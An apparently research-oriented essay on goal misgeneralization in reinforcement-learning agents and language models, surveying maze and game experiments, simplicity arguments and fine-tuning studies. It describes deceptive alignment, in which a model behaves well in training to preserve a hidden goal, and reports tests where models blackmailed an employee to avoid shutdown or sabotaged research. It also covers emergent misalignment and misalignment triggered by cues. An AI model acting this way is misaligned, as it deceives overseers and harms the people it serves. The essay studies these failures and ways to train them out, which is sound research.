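If several goals fit the training data equally well, training might be expected to produce the simplest. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 essay, gives a geometric reason. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a simple goal should require fewer of them to take particular values. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of possible solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, so training should be more likely to land on the surface.

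A simpler goal, which constrains fewer parameters, could take up far more of the parameter space. Suppose every parameter can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a goal needs certain parameters to fall within a particular interval of width 0.1. A goal that constrains one parameter then takes up 10% of the space, and a goal that constrains two takes up 1%. A goal that constrains 100 parameters takes up ten billion times as much space as one that constrains 110.

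However, training starts somewhere and moves in small steps rather than picking a point at random, so it may reach a complicated solution before it gets near a simple one. For this reason, a commenter on the essay suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much space each solution occupies. The essay proposes experiments, such as slightly disturbing a trained network hundreds of times, retraining it and measuring how the solutions spread out, but it reports no results.

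The argument also depends on the assumption that simple goals generally allow simple policies. According to the essay, a network's parameters encode a policy, which determines what to do in each situation, so a simple goal only favors a simple network if the policy for pursuing it is simple too. This isn't always so. In chess, the goal of winning is easy to describe, but playing well takes a great deal of knowledge. Similarly, if the storage agent is trained on only a few kinds of file, a short list of cues may take fewer parameters than predicting which files people will miss.

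Evidence from small networks is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' network learned a compact procedure, but Shaw and colleagues' network did not, and some of Abudy and colleagues' networks moved away from one. These experiments concern calculations rather than goals, but they show that training does not always favour the procedure that is simpler to describe.

Simplicity also depends on the concepts a system already has. As *Value systematization* points out, it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. For a model trained on a lot of text about people, "what the user would approve of" may be a simple goal, even if explaining it to a system without that background would take many pages. A simple goal may also require more complex plans, so adopting it doesn't necessarily make the system simpler as a whole.

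*Two Tales of AI Takeover* criticizes a stronger simplicity argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger suggests that once a model is capable enough, turning its rough motivations into long-term goals is a small and simple change. A model with almost any long-term goal could then behave well in training only as a means to that goal, which is known as deceptive alignment. Hubinger adds a counting argument that deceptive models are likely because a great many goals would lead to this behaviour, while alignment with human values requires something much more specific.

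The essay replies that a deceptive model is not obviously simpler than a helpful one, because it needs everything the helpful one needs to do its tasks, plus a permanent goal and probably a way to recognize when it could take control. Against the counting argument, the essay cites a parody by Quintin Pope, in which image generators secretly draw a llama in their early layers and erase it before drawing what the user asked for. There are countless possible llamas, but their number is no reason to expect one. Likewise, the number of possible long-term goals matters only if there is already reason to expect the model to have one. This is a good objection to counting alone, although evidence that training produces long-term goals would answer it.

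### Compact goals that nobody intended

Even if training favours compact goals, the most compact one may be wrong. "Free space that nobody will miss within a week" is no harder to state than the company's real aim, and it is easier to check. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such goals. An AI might seek high reward in the current training episode, reinforcement for each action, or being deployed. These goals are all simple and fit a wide range of training tasks, but none is what developers want.

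*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two goals produce the same answers throughout training but different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

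The researchers prove that if the same behaviour is best for two goals throughout training, a training method that may produce any agent with that behaviour may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as it would make some in other situations. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs as well as possible will predict the evaluator instead of giving its own honest answer.

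When the evaluator is perfect in training, the proof shows that the wrong goal is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods probably favour some capable agents over others. For example, they might favour simpler ones, but that could lead to either the right or the wrong goal, depending on whether engineers or code are easier for the model to represent.

Friedl and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to act optimally for the unintended goal in new situations. Like Shah and colleagues' definition, it could cover the storage agent with a patchy list, because one can always invent a scoring function that fits a system's behaviour after the fact. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* similarly distinguishes describing a system as maximizing something from showing that it works that way. To tell a wrong goal from a list, an experimenter has to name the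 goal in advance and use it to predict new behaviour.

### Where the comparison with verbs breaks down

Research on inflection suggests useful questions about goals, such as how often an exception occurred in training and which familiar cases a new one resembles. But speakers determine which past tense is correct. "Goed" would be correct if everyone said it, so Berko could reasonably use adults' answers as the standard for children's, whereas faulty code remains faulty even if every engineer approves it. A child who says "goed" will also keep hearing "went" for years, while the storage agent may never find out that the recordings mattered.

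It is also unclear what an agent should count, since Yang's Tolerance Principle sets a limit on exceptions for a given number of words. Suppose the storage agent has met 1,000 files, of which 300 were payroll or patent files that it had to keep. The limit is 144, so the agent should not form a general habit of deleting. If it instead counts kinds of file, and two kinds out of fifty are exceptions, the limit is 12 and it should form the habit. Linguists face a milder version of this problem when they divide words into classes, but they usually agree on what a word is. A language model's default may also come from its earlier training on text rather than from the examples its developers chose.

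Goals also guide planning, unlike verb endings. A child's mistake in saying "goed" does not affect what the child does next, but a wrong goal can direct everything else a system is able to do. The storage agent whose goal is to receive no complaints within a week could delay the messages that tell staff what it has deleted. The agent would then influence both the harm and the feedback that might have corrected it, so a small error rate on test cases could greatly understate the damage.

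Finally, a capable model may be able to reason about its own aims. Ngo suggests that a model could consider which broader value would best unite its present ones, then try to get training to reinforce that value. It could also behave well during training to keep a goal that its developers would otherwise remove. Berko could take the children's answers at face value because they had no reason to hide what they would normally say. But an experimenter who gives a model an unfamiliar case has to consider whether the model recognizes it as a test.

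## Experiments on goals learned by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Most experiments on what such agents learn to pursue use simple video games, where researchers can move one object, leave everything else unchanged, and watch the agent play hundreds of times.

### The coin and the keys

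CoinRun is a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns reward by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies.

This is goal misgeneralization, but it is less clear what the agent was pursuing. It could have learned to move right or to go to the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different things from the same rewards. The coin also had some effect on the agent's behavior, since the agent missed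 it less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys in a maze and earns reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show the keys it already holds.

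Neither experiment shows whether the agent had learned a goal or a habit. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent that wants to reach the far end behaves much like one that presses "right" and jumps when something is in the way. A level in which the agent had to go back left to get past an obstacle would distinguish the two. The mistake with the pictures looks like a response to a visual cue, but an agent that wanted keys and couldn't tell a picture from a real key would also make it.

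Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal test of whether a path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by fixed responses to what the system sees. The test gave a path to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, but gave only 7% to a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves instead of recording a trained agent, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

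Psychologists test whether an animal is acting from a goal or a habit by making the outcome less valuable. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes how experimenters train a rat to do something for food, let it eat its fill, and see whether it still performs the action when no food follows. The rat should stop if it was acting for the food and carry on if it was acting from habit. A trained CoinRun agent has no hunger to satisfy, and training it further on worthless coins would change the behaviour under test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests putting the coin directly in front of the agent instead. If the agent was heading for the end of the level to get the coin, it no longer has a reason to go there. The agent that ignores coins goes there anyway, so it was not after the coin, but the test doesn't show whether reaching the end is a goal or a habit.

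### Inside a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined this agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Predictions of its choice based on three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

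The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's behavior even when the number of steps was the same. The agent can't walk through walls, so if its only goal were to reach cheese quickly, only the number of steps would matter. It seems to have been drawn to cheese that looked close.

The researchers also found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activity laid out roughly like the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese lay elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese lay in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, though this didn't work for every location. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent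 better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

This is better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because the network stores a target that researchers can change, and the agent then finds its way to the new one. But the same agent also heads for the corner, and context affects which target it goes to. Shard theory predicts this, and Turner, one of the theory's main proponents, co-wrote the paper. However, the prediction from distances is only 11 percentage points better than the simple guess, so much of what determines the agent's choice of target is still unknown.

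Other agents seem to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's activity seemed to contain planned routes for the boxes, including in levels where new walls appeared during play and blocked the obvious route. A fixed habit would not explain this, so reinforcement learning can produce more than habits.

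### Training on levels that separate two goals

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the agent never gets more reward by choosing the cheese over the corner. Designers can address this by including some levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. But designers may not know which levels they need, and such levels may make up less than 2% of the training set.

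In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a way to automatically find levels that separate the true goal from an unintended one. They call the unintended goal a proxy, and they call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. Suppose that 1% of levels are distinguishing and that the best possible score on each level is 1. An agent that always goes to the corner, and so pursues the proxy perfectly, then loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training optimizes the average score but never perfectly, so it may well stop at this agent.

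The alternative is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most to gain. Its regret on a level is

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

and an adversary, a second part of the training program, looks for levels on which the regret is high. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary can choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the average loss rises from 0.01 to nearly 1. Training can't overlook a loss of that size. The researchers prove that an agent that comes close to minimizing the worst-case regret will also come close to the best possible score on the true goal, whatever mixture of these levels it later meets.

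The experiments used mazes with cheese in a corner or on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or 1% in the dish task, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods still worked at 1%. The best method, which also made small random changes to useful levels, worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

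That method had an unrealistic advantage, because it calculated the best possible score by solving each level exactly. In practice, a training program has to estimate this score, for example from the agent's best attempt so far. In keys and chests, an agent rarely does well by chance on a level with many keys and few chests, so the estimate is too low and the level seems to offer little room for improvement. With such estimates, the method did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that identifies difficult levels better, although its aim is good performance in new environments generally.

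The method also needs the reward to be correct on the distinguishing levels. An adversary could show the storage agent from the earlier example any number of irreplaceable recordings, but if nobody complained in time, deleting them would still earn points and the regret would be zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with better methods or more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more of these positions. If training simply replaced the goal "corner" with the goal "cheese", we would expect agents to reach the cheese either nearly everywhere or only near the corner. The partial successes look more like a list of heuristics that grows to cover more cases, although the comparison used only one trained agent for each combination of method and share of distinguishing levels.

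Shah and colleagues found a similar mixture in a game where agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. One agent had trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so collected fewer apples, though it still collected some. Its behaviour fell between the intended goal and a general preference for shields.

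Varied training can also weaken habits in agents that accept instructions. In *EVOKE*, training an agent on the same situations with different goals more than doubled the share of test pairs in which it chose correctly under both goals.

### Preferences among coloured shapes

Most of these experiments test whether an agent pursues the intended goal or one proxy for it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) instead measured each agent's preferences among many objects and tried to predict those preferences from the agent's training.

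The agents moved through small, randomly generated mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each on a second goal, which produced 96 more. The first analysis covered these 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

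The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs, using 100 mazes for each pair.

To find out whether the preferences were coherent, Brown and Young tried to summarize them by giving each object a single score. On this model, the probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is

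P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs across all agents. Training had not required this, because most of the objects had never earned the agent any reward.

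Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Agents also kept valuing features of earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red highly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

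### How the model produces these values

Brown and Young explain the preferences with a model that gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Each feature has a salience, which is fixed, and a weight, which training changes:

value of an object = Σ (salience × weight) over its features

Training on a goal object raises the weights of its features until the object's value reaches a limit. Each weight rises at a rate proportional to the feature's salience.

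Suppose that shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, that all weights start at zero and that the limit is 1. While an agent trains on a red cross, the weight for "cross" grows twice as fast as the weight for "red". The weights stop growing at 0.4 and 0.2, when 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 reaches the limit. A blue cross, which shares only the goal's shape, then has a value of 0.8, and a red ring, which shares only its colour, has a value of 0.2. Shape contributes four times as much as colour, although its salience is twice as high, because salience affects how fast the weight grows and then also multiplies the weight.

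Suppose the agent trains on a red diamond next. This object is already worth 0.2 because it is red, so training adds only 0.8. Training divides this in the same proportions as before, adding 0.64 to "diamond" and 0.16 to "red". The agent now values red at 0.36 and diamonds at 0.64, whereas an agent trained only on the red diamond would value them at 0.2 and 0.8. As in the experiments, the shared feature has grown stronger and left less for the new one to gain.

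The value of "cross" is still 0.8, because the second stage contained no crosses. The old goal, the red cross, is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16, more than the new goal's value of 1. In this simplified version of the model, a second round of training can leave an agent slightly preferring its first goal. The arithmetic closely resembles the learning rule Ramscar and colleagues used to explain how children stop saying "mouses", because both divide what remains to be learned among the cues that are present.

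The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, although no agent had a circle as its goal. The model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. The table compares its predictions with those of several alternatives. An error of 0 would mean the predicted frequencies matched the agents' choices exactly.

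| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Assume that all outcomes are equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use the model with only the last goal in training | 0.204 |
| Use the model but ignore the order of the goals | 0.153 |
| Use the full model | 0.151 |
| Fit a value for each feature to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| Fit a score for each object to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The last two methods are a benchmark for the others, since they use the agent's own choices instead of predicting them from its training. Knowing the earlier goals clearly improves predictions, but knowing their order adds little on average. The model, fitted only to agents with one goal, also made useful predictions for agents with two. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assigning equal probabilities.

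### Coherence without a single goal

An agent can pass the test of coherence without having a single compact goal. The agent in the example, after training only on the red cross, values the red cross at 1, a blue cross at 0.8, a red ring at 0.2 and a blue ring at 0. Its choices fit this order perfectly, but they come from separate values for "cross" and "red". It passes because the test requires only that each object have one number, and any sum of feature values provides that.

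An agent that wanted only the red cross would have no reason to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Consistent preferences among objects that were never goals are easier to explain if the agent responds to separate features or to overall similarity to its old goal.

These agents can reach the preferred object in mazes they have never seen, which takes more than a fixed series of moves, but their preferences resemble a list of heuristics. A system can therefore combine a general ability to reach targets with a list-like way of choosing them. If the storage agent were like this, it would give some protection to a file that shared one feature with payroll records, and more to a file that shared two. Its mistakes would be less uniform than those of an agent with one wrong goal, but easier to predict than those of an agent with unrelated habits.

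Feature values don't fully explain the agents' choices. Separate scores for each object fit the choices better than sums of feature values, with an error of 0.092 instead of 0.125. Some improvement is expected, because the object scores use 24 numbers per agent and the feature values only ten. But the error of a simpler version of the model, in which features can't affect one another, also fell from 0.177 to 0.161 when the researchers let it give extra value to particular combinations, so some agents may value "red cross" partly as a unit. Brown and Young inferred all these values from behaviour, so finding out whether the networks store them separately would take a study like that of Mini and colleagues.

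### One seed per agent

All of Brown and Young's agents used the same kind of network, the same training method and the same small mazes, and none had more than two goals in training. Real systems may also pursue things that are hard to break down into features like colour and shape.

The researchers also trained each agent with only one random seed. They point out that many agents had similar training histories, which partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for the averages, but a difference between two particular agents could come from their seeds as much as from their training.

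The preference for shape also conflicts with an earlier result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the goal's colour, 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this behaviour in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze.

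In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The researchers trace much of this difference to how the network receives colour. A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels of the image, so an agent can learn to find it through either one. An agent that relies on the red channel has trouble seeing the green line and goes to the gem, while one that relies on the green channel can see both objects. An apparent preference for colour over shape can therefore depend on which channel the agent happened to use. This doesn't explain all the differences, and some agents fitted neither pattern.

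Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If researchers had trained only that agent, they could easily have mistaken its preference for the normal result of the training.

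## Experiments on values trained into language models

An agent that plays a simple game usually starts from random weights, so whatever it pursues comes from playing that game. A language model is first pretrained on ordinary text, which describes people and machines behaving well and badly. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or tasks. In a situation that fine-tuning did not cover, the model's behaviour may come from either stage.

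### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that placed language models from several developers in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the model works as an agent that reads and answers a company's emails. The emails show that an employee, Kyle, is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown.

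*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. It averages the results of three kinds of test, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model did so after different kinds of further training. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

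| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts, and the assistant resisted the temptation in all of them. To make the second set, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules, and then deleted the instruction before training. The assistant again resisted every time, but it explained why more often.

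In the third kind of training, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a limit and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. This training used 1/28 as much text as the larger set of test-like dilemmas and did equally well on the tests. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that training that closely resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on audits it had not targeted.

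If the model had learned only a list of narrow responses, examples close to the tests should have helped most. The advice must have taught something broader. The weak effect of the first training set is harder to interpret because the model already behaved well 78% of the time. Good answers it wrote itself may have differed little from its usual output, leaving training little to change. Answers with explicit ethical reasoning differed more. A comparison with answers that were equally unusual but contained no ethical reasoning would show how much the reasoning itself mattered.

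### Habits from pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap that habits from pretraining filled. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while the tests made it act on its own. On their account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts like an AI character in such a story, often one from science fiction. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehaviour, which would be surprising if rewards had caused it.

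Here, pretraining supplies the default behavior and safety training supplies the exceptions. When no exception applies, the model falls back on the default and blackmails Kyle, roughly as a child who doesn't recall "went" adds the regular ending and says "goed".

One test of this account changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had a randomly chosen name. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on the name, which should not matter to a model that has learned a general rule against sabotage.

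The researchers then tried to change the default. They took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs behaving well, then on ordinary chats. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. In a larger experiment, they combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

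The rate kept falling as the collection of documents grew, up to 350 million tokens. This gradual decline does not rule out sharp thresholds like the one in Yang's Tolerance Principle, because the rate is an average across scenarios. It would also fall smoothly if the model switched abruptly from blackmail to honesty in one scenario after another.

These experiments support the idea of a default from pretraining, but they don't show that science fiction created it. A model can also learn by example from stories, because the narrator explains what the AI is thinking and why it acts as it does. Many of the stories in the larger experiment showed an AI with good "mental health" setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

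### A principle, a character or wider coverage

The advice could have improved the model's behaviour in several ways. The model may have learned a principle, such as not using unethical means to reach a goal, and applied it to its own case. It may have taken on a different persona that is honest both when it advises and when it acts. Or the advice may have covered so many kinds of situation that those in the tests were among them.

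Coverage of situations alone doesn't explain the results. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, although the users' dilemmas were just as varied. Similarly, the two sets of test-like dilemmas differed mainly in their answers, but one reduced the rate to 15% and the other to 3%.

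The range of situations covered in training still matters, however. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat tasks used in reinforcement learning, and made the instructions more varied. Although the tools were no use for the tasks, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster. A model that had fully learned a principle would not need to practise it with tool descriptions present, so some of this model's good behaviour must have depended on the situation looking like an ordinary chat, as it would if the model had learned a list of heuristics.

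A principle and a persona are harder to tell apart. After training on advice, the model listed five options for dealing with Kyle. It rejected blackmail as coercion to preserve itself and decided to comply because the company's leaders had approved the shutdown. It looks as if the model was applying a principle, but a model playing an honest character would write much the same thing, and training had given this one practice in writing such passages.

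A model's explanation may also have little to do with what produces its behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models become able to leave more of their reasoning unwritten, the written part reveals less about how they reached a decision.

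Changing the AI's name in the scenario could also help tell these explanations apart. The improvement should shrink under another name if training on advice strengthened a persona called Claude, but not if it taught a principle. A related result suggests that the persona matters. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently know what Claude values without fully adopting those values.

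### From insecure code to bad advice

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour far beyond the kind shown in its examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Betley and other researchers reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant gave users insecure code without being asked for it or warning them about it. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend.

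The model seems to have learned both a weak general tendency to give misaligned answers and a stronger one for contexts like those in training. A broad rule such as "harm the user" would explain its bad medical advice, which a list of programming habits does not, but such a rule should apply everywhere. The model gave misaligned answers to only about 20% of the researchers' standard test questions, and the share rose to 65% when the questions were worded like a programming task.

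Personas offer another explanation for the spread. The online post *thousand dimensional structure 1* summarizes a version by Marks and other researchers, the Persona Selection Model. Pretraining gives the model a range of characters that it can imitate, and fine-tuning changes how likely each one is, according to Bayes' rule:

P(persona | example) = P(persona) × P(example | persona) / P(example)

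Suppose that before fine-tuning, the assistant has a 95% probability of being a helpful expert, 4% of being a careless programmer and 1% of being a malicious one. When someone asks for code, the expert writes insecure code without a warning 1% of the time, the careless programmer 30% and the malicious one 60%. After one insecure example, the probabilities of the three characters are 35%, 44% and 22%. After two, they are 1%, 49% and 49%. The malicious character also gives bad medical advice, so fine-tuning makes such advice more likely even though no example mentioned medicine.

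On this account, fine-tuning teaches the model little that is new. It mostly switches the model to a persona it has already learned, just as someone who speaks English and German switches to German grammar after hearing two words of German. A persona can look like a newly learned rule because many kinds of behaviour change together.

The same calculation explains the result of one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. All three characters would write insecure code on request, so the examples are weak evidence about which one is present. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

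The calculation can't describe training exactly. With these numbers, each further example doubles the odds of the malicious programmer over the careless one, so after many examples the malicious programmer should be almost certain. Yet GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably. A malicious character might often give good answers to avoid suspicion, but if the theory allows for that, almost any rate of bad answers would fit it. To test the theory, researchers would need to specify in advance which traits belong to a persona and how strongly those traits are correlated.

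In a December 2025 study of "weird generalization", Betley and other researchers found more direct evidence for personas. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers about personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner's music, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions included a request for an unusual answer format. When later prompts included the same request, the model sometimes identified itself as Hitler and gave misaligned answers on other subjects. Without it, the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally.

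The model could not have learned its harmful answers as a list from the 90 examples, because details such as liking Wagner are harmless. The examples also contained no general statement about harming people. The most natural explanation is that the answers in the examples together pointed to a person the model already knew from pretraining. This is an extreme case with a famous individual. It shows that fine-tuning can select a persona from scattered clues, but it is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning on insecure code works the same way.

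### How far a trained behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive flattery) spread beyond the training examples. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly, so it is close to a rule. In the main experiments on unsafe advice, they fine-tuned five models on bad answers to questions about medicine or extreme sports, then asked them about other topics, such as cooking and home repairs. Another language model judged how many answers were unsafe.

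The rate on a new topic followed the rate on the training topic closely:

z(new topic) ≈ α + β × z(training topic)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. The formula then predicts that 16% of home-repair answers are unsafe when 16% of medical answers are, and 50% when 84% of medical answers are. A smaller β means the behaviour spreads less to other topics as it becomes stronger on the training topic.

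For each pair of topics, models from different developers fell on roughly the same line. Changing the training length or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along that line, so weaker spread came with weaker learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's rates from the other four, the fit was very good for sycophancy (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and moderate for unsafe advice (0.67).

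Sycophancy was about equally common on new topics and on the training topic, as expected if the model had learned a rule such as "flatter the user" that applies to any topic. Unsafe advice spread less completely, and the researchers could limit it by training only the last three layers of the network. β for the spread from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Sycophancy spread equally well in both cases. A single switch between personas would not easily explain why the choice of layers affected the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy.

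The unsafe advice can also be explained without a malicious persona. Medicine, sports, cooking and home repairs all involve physical risk, so a fairly broad heuristic such as "play down the danger" would produce unsafe advice in all four. Unrelated questions, like those on which the insecure-code models praised Nazis, better test whether a model's whole character has changed.

What the model learned in pretraining can even reverse the effect. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model from different points in its pretraining on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed several times as pretraining went on. The paper's tentative explanation is that the internal patterns linking insecure code to bad behaviour can break and recover during pretraining. This fits the persona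 explanation, since a model can select only a persona available to it, but it would also fit any other account in which fine-tuning builds on connections from pretraining. Either way, the fine-tuning examples alone do not determine how a model will generalize.

### Bad behaviour that depends on a cue

Emergent misalignment can persist even when mixing good examples with the bad ones appears to remove it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?". But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

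The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when the model was told to write its answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code.

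The learning rule that Ramscar and colleagues applied to "mouses" would produce this pattern. The ordinary chats would weaken the general cue (any request) as a predictor of bad behaviour, but not the specific cue (a request that looks like programming). On this reading, the model has learned good behaviour as a default and bad behaviour as an exception.

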